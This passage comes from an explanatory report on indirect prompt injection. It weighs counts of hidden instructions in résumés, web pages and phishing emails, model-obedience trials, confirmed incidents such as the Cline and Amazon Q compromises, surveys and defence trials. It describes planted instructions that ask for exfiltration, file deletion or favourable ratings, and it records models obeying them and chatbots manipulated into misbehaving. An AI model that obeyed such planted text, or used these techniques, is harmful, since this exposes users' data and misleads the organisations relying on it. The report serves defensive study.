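| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey, in Fortune | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

The two Greenhouse figures are hard to reconcile. The 1% is a share of résumés, while the 41% is a share of people, who may have tried the trick only once. But if those people send as many applications as everyone else, a 1% share means that only about one in 40 of their résumés contains hidden text. Since applicants tend to reuse a résumé, the survey more likely overstates the practice or picked up something broader, such as adding visible keywords. ManpowerGroup's 10% may reflect a different pool of applicants or a looser definition.

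### Effects on screening software

None of these counts shows whether the hidden text helped anyone. The hireEZ data contain no hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on live systems, where they might have affected real applicants.

Individual accounts conflict on whether hidden prompts help applicants. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, and six interviews and a job from about 30 with hidden prompts. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but she sent the two versions at different times, perhaps for different kinds of jobs, and nobody knows whether an AI model read either one. Readers are also more likely to hear from applicants for whom the trick seemed to work. Recruiters have rejected other applicants after finding the hidden text, and one recruiter in North Carolina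 said she does so almost every week.

The job site Indeed ran a more controlled test. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) used five OpenAI models to rate how well applicants met an employer's criteria, and tried 24 ways of setting up each model. They added one of ten manipulative texts, repeated three times, to each résumé. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced how often the model found no evidence that an applicant met a criterion.

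| Model | Successful attacks, all set-ups | Successful attacks, best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of attacks, not of applicants. Each attack ran on the same 50 pairs of applicants and jobs, and the whole batch counted as one success or failure. A text that helped a few applicants slightly might therefore have counted as a failure, and a success doesn't mean that all 50 benefited. The best set-up for each model was also tested with only ten attacks, none of which adapted to the safeguards.

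*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result, because a higher rating on one criterion may not change who gets an interview. The test used artificial résumés and included paraphrased attacks meant to evade filters. With a full set of filters in place, 16.7% of attacks still worked, but none did once the software kept the résumé's text separate from its own instructions.

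The benefit to an applicant also depends on how many others use the same tactic. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added subtle self-promotion to résumés without claiming new qualifications. This reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage shrank quickly as more candidates used it and collapsed once the practice was widespread, since not everyone can move up in a ranking. When candidates differed in quality, the text helped less on average but sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

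If only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, most applicants who use it compete with few others who do. Baxi and colleagues found manipulation most effective in that situation. The person most likely to be harmed is a slightly better candidate who misses an interview as a result. Neither that candidate nor the employer would ordinarily find out, so such harm could be fairly common without appearing in a list of incidents.

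## Counts of hidden instructions on the web and in email

Anyone with a website or an email account can hide instructions where an AI assistant may read them, even if no conference or employer has asked them for a document. Since 2025, several teams have searched web pages and email for such text. They count attempts, though some publish only a few examples and no total.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

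Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions, and used software to search for all of them at once, because checking every page with a language model would have cost too much. The search found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. Fewer than half, 12,075, were real instructions to an AI system.

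These instructions were on 9,676 pages, which gives a prevalence of

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0000081

or about eight pages per million. Only 285 hosts had any, about 11 per million. For comparison, about 700 résumés per million in the hireEZ data contained an instruction for a model.

The study's total is higher, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, because the team added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue computers connected to the internet. These extra instructions can't be used to calculate prevalence because the researchers asked the services only for pages that matched their phrases, which leaves no total number of pages to divide by.

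Many of the 15,387 instructions are copies or near-copies, so their number is a poor guide to how many people wrote them. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the instructions. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another appears with hardly any variation on 1,018 hosts, about half the hosts in the combined data. It probably comes from a single company or piece of server software rather than a thousand separate decisions.

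### Text that browsers don't display

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. More than half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before the page itself. Others were in programmers' comments or in data meant for search engines. A further 2,703 were in the body of the page but hidden, for example in text the same colour as the background. When the researchers opened the pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of the instructions on the screen.

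The prevalence figure includes many instructions that would never reach an assistant. Software that extracts text from a page usually drops the headers and comments, so an assistant that relies on it wouldn't receive instructions hidden there.

The researchers also checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction. This shows that many instructions stay up for a long time, but it doesn't give a growth rate, because it leaves out pages whose owners removed an instruction before October 2025. Other instructions disappear quickly. By January, about a third of those in the body of a page had gone, in some cases because a job advertisement had expired.

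### Why people plant them

The researchers read the instructions and worked out what each was for. Some had more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than 15,387:

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by requesting useless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding other instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
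| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Exfiltration | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl data, the sites' operators wrote 81% of the instructions. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments. Most of the instructions seem to have been meant for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, rather than for an employee's assistant.

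Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two are hard to tell apart. A site owner may ask a crawler for random numbers to spoil data it is taking without permission, and one of the paper's examples of data protection opens with that request. Instructions that expose bots are also mostly defensive and work much like the markers at ICML. For example, an employer's application form might tell any AI that fills it in to use a particular phrase, which would show that the applicant used AI.

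The attempts that would most worry a hospital or a bank are rare. Of the 13 attempts at exfiltration, nine were requests for an AI system's confidential settings and four were requests for secrets such as access keys. Another 157 were instructions to run harmful commands, such as deleting a database. The researchers think both kinds were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records, so even one success could be serious.

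### Trials of the instructions on 13 models

To find out whether models would obey, the researchers picked 100 different instructions and one page containing each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read all the answers:

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
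| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models followed the instruction 8% of the time when reading plain text, the highest rate. The other groups of models followed it 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in the same format. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code around the text indicates to the model that the text was hidden or out of place, and that converting the page to plain text removes this code.

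Some of the rates are low partly because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models to process. But excluding the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had the same low rate with few failures. The format therefore seems to matter. This is a concern for retrieval-based assistants, because the software that prepares documents for a knowledge base often reduces them to plain text.

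The plain-text rate may also be too low. If some of the 100 instructions came from headers or comments, the plain-text versions wouldn't have contained them, so the models couldn't have obeyed them.

The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the injected instruction in 25% of their trials, compared with 5% for the small models. In six trials, a model identified the instruction but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

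These rates are far below those in the LLMail-Inject contest's replays, where attacks that people had worked on for weeks succeeded 22.8% of the time even on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The web instructions were fixed texts that nobody had tuned to a particular model. Many were jokes, and following one usually only spoiled a summary. The models had no tools, so the trials don't show whether an agent would have sent a payment or deleted a file.

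Combining the two results gives a rough idea of the risk from a page picked at random:

8.1 per million × 3.9% ≈ 0.3 per million

At that rate, an assistant reading random pages as plain text would obey a planted instruction about once in three million pages. Real assistants read pages that search engines rank highly, and the researchers found fewer instructions on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. But an attacker can work to raise a page's ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns that did so. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The average rate across the web understates the risk to someone whose question leads straight to such a page.

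### Google's scan of the same archive

Google searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases and published its findings in April 2026. It used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The findings largely agree with Khodayari's. Most instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, or harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their time.

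A small number of instructions were written to steal data, and a few to make the AI delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work. It also found little use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The most quoted figure from the scan is a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* repeats it and, like Google, interprets it as a sign of growing interest in these attacks. But Google gives no count for either month, so the rise could be eight instructions if it found 25 in November, or 80,000 if it found 250,000. Khodayari's data suggest a number near the lower end. They contain at most 170 instructions aimed at exfiltration or running harmful commands, from about half of one edition of the archive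 plus the two other services. If Google's malicious category held about 300, the rise would be roughly a hundred instructions in an archive of two to three billion pages.

Three months is also a short period, and each edition of the archive covers a somewhat different set of pages, so the percentage alone is weak evidence for a trend. It also doesn't show the trend's scale. The rise may still be real, and Google has reasons to expect more of these attacks, since AI systems can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

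### Web examples from security companies

Companies that sell protection against these attacks have published more alarming reports. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases in March 2026 and concluded that attackers were already using the technique in earnest. In the most elaborate case, which it first reported in December 2025, a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to tell an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. The page's author hid them in many different ways, presumably hoping that one would get through. This was clearly a criminal attempt, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad-checking system.

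Unit 42 also breaks down the instructions by aim. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%) and data destruction (14.2%). Without the number of instructions or pages behind them, these percentages don't show how prevalent such instructions are. Unit 42 rates severity by the author's apparent aim, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database rates as critical even if no assistant with a database ever reads the page, or if the author meant it as a joke.

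The security company Forcepoint found ten live pages with hidden instructions by searching for four well-known phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, to delete files and to hand over an access key. Others look more like pranks, including an instruction to write a poem about corn, one to put the word "cows" in the summary, and one labelled "AI funnies". The access key instruction also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

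Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint searched or identify any assistant that followed the hidden instructions. Forcepoint later called the ten finds "working attacks" in its marketing, which goes beyond this evidence. The site with the PayPal instruction is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' cases would count it twice.

Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Khodayari's 54 templates show that such repetition is common, but people also copy well-known phrases from one another, as researchers who hid prompts in their papers apparently did. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their much larger collection.

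### Phishing emails written for two readers

Hidden instructions in email are harder to count because only mail providers and security companies can search private mailboxes. In October 2026 the email-security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters based on sender reputation. The email carried a password-protected attachment and included the password in the message. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text could make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent, giving them a second reason to open it.

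This kind of attack needs much less from the assistant than EchoLeak did, because a misleading summary is enough and the assistant doesn't have to send anything out or use any tool. Barracuda also described an invoice with a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task. An employee who acted on it could have wired money to the attacker. According to Mascellino, Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

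Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts in ordinary-looking emails more than a year earlier, so the idea isn't new to criminals. The company sells email security, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the threat, but it also sees a lot of real mail that independent researchers can't.

Reports of hidden text in phishing emails often don't involve instructions to an AI assistant. In July 2026 Barracuda counted more than a million phishing emails that used "text salting", according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026). These emails contain large amounts of harmless hidden text, which makes them look innocent to a filter. The text doesn't instruct an assistant, so the million is not a count of prompt injections. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes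 other senders who do hide instructions, but aim them at the AI models in spam filters. If that works, the email reaches the inbox, but the sender still has to fool the reader.

An expert who examines an email may still be unable to tell what its hidden text was for. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a 2025 phishing email with text that closely resembled an AI prompt. The analyst who examined it thought the text was probably an injection, but warned that it could have been meaningless filler or a false trail.

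### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft traced 50 prompts to 31 companies, and most were behind buttons that offer to summarise a page. They work like the link attacks on Copilot and Rovo, except that they instruct the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source instead of to provide data.

All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to free software, including plugins, that adds such buttons to a website. Its makers advertise it as a way to get more mentions in AI answers. Many of the businesses probably regarded the links as ordinary marketing rather than an attack.

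The effect could go further than the company intends because, as Microsoft points out, an assistant that trusts a site may also trust strangers' comments on it. A hospital employee who clicked such a button on a health company's blog could later get an answer that is based on a reader's comment but carries the authority of the company's name.

Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not emails, clicks or altered memories, so its figures don't show how many people were affected. An employer could learn more about its own staff by using searches published by Microsoft, which sells the security software involved. Customers can run these searches on their mail and chat records to find the links and, in some cases, see who clicked on them. Only the assistant's list of saved memories shows whether a click changed anything, and the user can also delete the entry there.

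### What the searches miss

A search for known phrases finds only the hidden instructions that use them, and skilled attackers have good reason to avoid wording that a scanner can recognise. Many of the successful emails in the LLMail-Inject contest contained no obvious command, and the EchoLeak email was written as if to an employee. A search for orders to ignore earlier instructions would probably have missed these emails. The low sophistication that Google reports is therefore partly a result of how it searched.

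The searches also leave out false information that contains no instructions, such as the page about bixonimania or a forged leave policy. This may be the larger gap for a retrieval-based assistant.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and note that their method can miss instructions in other languages, in code or in images. A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The archive skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media and all of institutions' mail and internal files. Google plans a separate study of social media. None of these searches provides a figure for shared drives, support tickets or supplier documents, which were the entry points in the demonstrations on workplace products.

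A search of pages or emails also cannot show what happened when an assistant read them. Khodayari's trials come closest to showing this, but they used the researchers' own set-up and a single task. To measure how often hidden instructions succeed in real use, someone would have to compare what working assistants read with what they then did. The companies that run the assistants, and some of the institutions that use them, may have the records to do this, but none of these counts uses those records.

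## Confirmed attacks on organisations, and what surveys add

Under a strict test, an attack on an organisation is confirmed if an outsider acted without permission, the target was a system in real use, and the organisation, its vendor or an investigator has described what happened. Proofs of concept such as EchoLeak do not meet the first condition. A case can meet all three even if the attack did not succeed.

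### Pranks on public chatbots

The first well-known cases were direct prompt injections against customer-service chatbots. In December 2023 a user got the website chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell a new car for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't sell the car at that price. In January 2024 a customer trying to trace a parcel got the UK chatbot of the delivery company DPD to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

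Both attacks succeeded, since the chatbots did what the users wanted, but the chatbots only produced text, and the companies suffered little beyond embarrassment. The cases became famous because the users posted screenshots. Someone who plants a document for another person's assistant usually doesn't see the answer, and a thief would not want to publish it.

### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services. In July 2025 an outsider got malicious material into an official release of its extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) cites a 404 Media report that the material was a prompt instructing the assistant to wipe data. Someone who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the extension's public source code on 13 July and then received administrator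 access. The altered version came out on 17 July.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from 23 July, confirms much of this. AWS traced the intrusion to an access token with broader rights than it should have had. It found that the material shipped with the extension but failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS revoked the credentials, withdrew the version and released a clean one.

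This was a confirmed attempt. The instructions reached customers' computers, but the assistant never acted on them, apparently because of a mistake by the attacker and not a safeguard. SC Media mentions more than 964,000 installations, but that number covers the whole life of the extension. AWS gives no figure for the altered version.

The case is also not a typical example of prompt injection, because the attacker changed the product itself, whereas most indirect injections change something the product reads. AWS refers only to "malicious code", not to a prompt. Someone with that much access could have added ordinary malware, so the serious fault was the token that allowed the access.

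### Cline

The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, is the clearest public case of planted text leading to a real loss. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the project set up Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while handling it. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a report, get Claude to run commands, and from there reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

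Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published the details on 9 February, then removed the faulty set-up within 30 minutes. But the project deleted the wrong token while replacing the credentials, so the exposed one kept working, although the page staff used to check showed no active tokens.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. A blog post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, because one person could download the package several times and automated systems download packages too.

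The harm was modest. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline reports that nobody accessed users' data. Cline compared the altered package with a genuine one and found no other significant changes, then checked every release since December and found no other tampering. But OpenClaw can have full access to the machine it runs on, and the same token would have let a more hostile attacker distribute something much worse.

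Cline describes the flaw and calls the token exposed, but doesn't say that someone used a planted bug report to get it, so that step is an inference. In an update that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan denies testing the flaw on Cline's own project and describes using a copy. Cline also thanks Khan for identifying signs of compromise in its nightly release process, which suggests that someone else had already broken in. The programmer Willison (2026) concludes that an anonymous attacker exploited the flaw Khan had reported. That is by far the most natural reading, although Cline has not published a log of Claude following the planted text.

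The same arrangement could expose users who aren't programmers. A city council would be exposed in much the same way if the assistant that sorts its complaints inbox could also run programs.

### Other reports from 2026

Attackers kept trying after Cline. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing a prompt meant to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. UAC-0099 presumably hoped that a model would refuse to continue when it reached the mention of nuclear weapons. The attacker is real, but its intent isn't evidence that any analysis failed. The payment scam that Zscaler found on the web, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in July, is also an attempt with no known victim. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing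 tools for use against AI agents, which is an earlier stage than an attempted attack.

Headlines can make research look like an attack. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* is about a weakness worth fixing, not a confirmed attack. Researchers found files on 120 domains that were written to guide AI tools and referred to names nobody had claimed. A criminal could claim those names and wait for an agent to install whatever they put there.

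These are the cases that pass the test, including the two court cases:

| Case | What the outsider achieved | Level | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | The chatbot agreed to a one-dollar sale | Success | Embarrassment |
| DPD, 2024 | The chatbot swore and mocked the company | Success | Embarrassment, AI feature switched off |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Malicious material in an official release | Attempt | No change to customers' systems, according to AWS |
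| Cline, February 2026 | A stolen token and an altered release | Success, with limited harm | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads |
| Connecticut and Brazilian courts, 2026 | Hidden text in court documents | Attempt | No known effect on a ruling |

### Theft through a document or email assistant

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case in which an outsider stole data from a company, hospital, court, university or public body by planting text for its document or email assistant to read. A single search can miss cases, particularly those reported only in a local paper or a court record. The closest case is Cline, but there the attacker stole a credential from a software project through a tool that sorted bug reports.

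Some writers describe such thefts as established fact. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writes that agents are acting on hidden instructions, resulting in stolen data and credentials. The article cites Google and Forcepoint, which both found instructions on web pages but did not name any organisation that had lost anything. Freestone's other examples, such as a flaw in the AI assistant of the monitoring service Grafana, are researchers' demonstrations. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to data, and the article recommends that kind of control.

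### What the surveys counted

Surveys can reach victims who would never go public, because respondents stay anonymous. But their results depend on what respondents noticed and how they understood the question.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific between March and May 2025. Of these leaders, 32% said that their organisation had experienced an attack on AI applications in the previous 12 months that "leveraged the application prompt", and 29% reported attacks on the infrastructure behind such applications.

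The 32% may include organisations that faced only failed attempts, because Gartner's release doesn't separate attempts from successes. It also doesn't separate direct from indirect injection. Gartner illustrates the category with people who write prompts to make a chatbot produce biased or malicious output. A customer who teased a company's chatbot, as a DPD customer did, would presumably count even if the chatbot didn't go along with it.

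Gartner analyst Akif Khan gives a better guide to harm in Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* (2025). About two-thirds of respondents had experienced no such attack, and about 5% (roughly 15 organisations) had suffered a major incident. Khan concluded that the threat is serious but not the biggest that organisations face.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out a yearly study of data breaches that IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach, and another 8% weren't sure. Among the organisations with such an incident, 17% put it down to prompt injection and 15% to data poisoning.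 They could give more than one answer. In numbers of organisations, this comes to

600 × 0.13 × 0.17 ≈ 13 for prompt injection

600 × 0.13 × 0.15 ≈ 12 for data poisoning

or about 2% of the sample each. Since every organisation in the sample had already had a breach, these can't be read as rates for organisations in general.

Thirteen is still more than the public record contains. If the survey answers are right, some organisations have suffered breaches through prompt injection without being publicly named. Of all the organisations that had an AI incident of any type, 31% reported unauthorised access to sensitive data and 23% reported losing money.

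But the respondents may have used the labels loosely. They attributed 24 per cent of the AI incidents, at about 19 organisations, to model inversion, a technique for reconstructing a model's training data from its answers. The technique is difficult and better known from research papers than from accounts of crime. Some respondents may have chosen that label whenever a chatbot revealed something it shouldn't have. "Data poisoning" could likewise cover a corrupted database that had no effect on the assistant's answers.

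The next edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share with an incident involving AI models or applications rose to 21%, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The rise may partly reflect wider use of AI. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each.

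IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from incidents involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The article doesn't give the number of incidents, but if prompt injection had the same share as the year before, there would be about 21. With that few, replacing one $5 million breach with a $20 million one would raise the average by $0.7 million. The average also includes the full cost of each breach, even though prompt injection may have played only a part.

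IBM also reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. However, most organisations in the study lacked such controls, with only 40% using them on their AI models and data.

News reports often confuse attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. IBM's most prominent finding in 2026 was that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI to fake a voice or write malware. Those breaches cost $6 million on average. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) mistakenly gives that figure as the average for all breaches.

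The British government runs a survey that is not tied to selling a product. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025, estimates that 43% of UK businesses identified a cyber breach or attack in the previous year. Phishing affected 38%. The summary has no figure for prompt injection or any other attack on AI systems. The survey would probably count an email with hidden instructions for an assistant, like those Barracuda described, as phishing.

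| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Attacks through an AI application's prompt, successful or not | 32% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations with a data breach | Breaches involving prompt injection | About 2% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations with a data breach | Breaches of AI models or applications, of any type | 21% |
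| DSIT and the Home Office, 2025/2026 | UK businesses | Any breach or attack they identified | 43% |

Gartner's 32% is higher than the 2% in IBM's 2025 report mostly because Gartner counted attempted attacks, while IBM counted those that caused harm. The samples also differ, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a success rate.

### Why the public record is thin

To prove that a planted document changed an answer, an investigator needs the question, the passages the assistant retrieved, the answer and a record of any actions the assistant took. If the assistant kept only the conversation, or someone has since edited the document, the investigator can't trace the answer back to it. Few small organisations are well placed to keep such records. In the British survey, only 30% of businesses monitored user activity on their systems.

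Someone must also suspect an attack. A ransomware victim finds out when the computers stop working, but a lecturer whose assistant tells her she has eight weeks of leave sees an ordinary answer with a link. Outsiders are also less likely to report these attacks. In IBM's 2025 study, organisations' own security teams discovered only half of all breaches, and well-meaning third parties or the attackers revealed the rest. If data stolen through an assistant later turns up for sale, the victim may learn of the theft but never find out how the data was taken.

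Organisations have only narrow duties to report attacks. In Britain and the EU, they must tell the regulator about a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty doesn't cover a false leave policy, a bad purchasing decision or a misleading summary of a contract. Companies listed in the United States must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, but they may leave out technical details that would hamper their response. Neither rule requires an organisation to tell the public that its assistant followed an attacker's instructions. Among UK businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation, and reports to a bank or an insurer remain private.

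When an assistant's wrong answer harms a customer or an employee, the organisation can also settle the complaint confidentially. Nobody can count these settlements, so there may be many or none.

Incident databases have the same gaps because they rely on published reports. The AI Incident Database has an entry for Cline, with accounts from the project, Khan and security companies. Cline could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because anyone could download and examine the altered package. If a hospital's assistant leaked a patient's letter, the public would have no such evidence to examine. The number of reports in a database is also a poor measure of how often incidents happen, because one well-publicised incident can lead to a dozen reports.

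### Hidden or rare

There might instead be few confirmed attacks because few have happened. Criminals have easier and more familiar ways to get into an organisation, so they may have no reason to attack its assistant.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) offers the best evidence for this view because it draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm. In early 2026, attackers targeted AI systems mainly with traditional methods, such as tampering with the software around the models. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to different AI models. The group stole passwords and access keys from affected systems without needing to manipulate a model, and made money from them through ransomware and extortion gangs. IBM's list of common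 causes and the low sophistication that Google found in its search of the web both fit this account.

The Amazon Q case fits too, since the attacker succeeded mainly by getting an access token. In the Cline case, however, planting text seems to have been the easier method. It required only a free account and a bug report, and it opened the way to credentials that the attacker would otherwise have had to steal. Whether ordinary methods are easier therefore depends on what the assistant reads and what it can do. They probably are easier against an assistant that only summarises policies, but perhaps not against an agent that handles strangers' messages and can run commands.

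The lack of public cases can't settle the matter by itself. The expected number is a product:

public cases = thefts × share noticed × share traced to the assistant × share made public

Suppose 500 thefts take place in a year, and victims notice 10% of them, trace 25% of those to the assistant and make 10% of the traced cases public. On average, 1.25 cases a year would become public, and about 29% of years would have none. With only 5 thefts a year, nearly every year would have none. These figures are invented, but they show that a year with no public cases is compatible with either 5 thefts or 500.

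Better evidence could come from vendors' logs of assistants in use. Finding many successful attacks that nobody had noticed would show that the attacks are hidden, while finding almost no planted text would suggest that they are rare. Investigators at Mandiant and its competitors could also check an assistant's records in every breach whose entry point they can't find. They see many breaches, but only ones that a victim has already noticed.

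Organisations could place decoy files, such as one containing a false password that no employee would use, where only an assistant is likely to fetch them. An attempt to use the password would reveal a leak even if all the assistant's answers had looked normal. Criminal markets could also provide clues. Tools like those Underhill describes could be speculative, but if criminals kept paying for them month after month, some of the attacks would presumably be making money.

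## Trials of defences, and the dispute over whether the problem can be solved

An institution that uses an AI assistant has to decide how to protect it, whether thefts through assistants are rare or just go undetected. A good trial of a defence measures both how often attacks still succeed and how much ordinary work the assistant can do, because an assistant that refused every request would be secure but of no use to the institution.

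Many trials use AgentDojo, the set of mock workplaces in which CAISI attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the set with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacks usually follow fixed templates, so the results tend to make defences look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

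### Filters on incoming text

A filter inspects an email, file or web page before the assistant's model reads it. Some filters look for known phrases, while others use a second model to recognise injections. An operator can add a filter to almost any assistant without changing its main model.

Filters do stop many attacks, as the detectors in the LLMail-Inject contest did, but a suspicious message may also contain something the user needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how many of the users' tasks GPT-4o completed in AgentDojo while under attack:

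| Defence | All tasks | Banking tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 78.2% | 50.2% |
| Filter that detects injections | 32.0% | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| Marking untrusted text | 66.2% | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% | 81.0% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o completed only about half as many tasks with the filter as with no defence. A more accurate filter would presumably cause a smaller drop. The benchmark also lowers the scores in every row somewhat, because in some tests the planted text replaces information the task requires, such as the details of a bill, so the model could not complete the task under any defence.

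David C advises particular caution about filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

That warning is fair for an assistant that can leak a whole mailbox in one message, but too strong for one that can only write a misleading summary, because stopping 99% of attacks on it prevents most of the harm. A filter may also force an attacker to make many attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason.

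### Marking untrusted text

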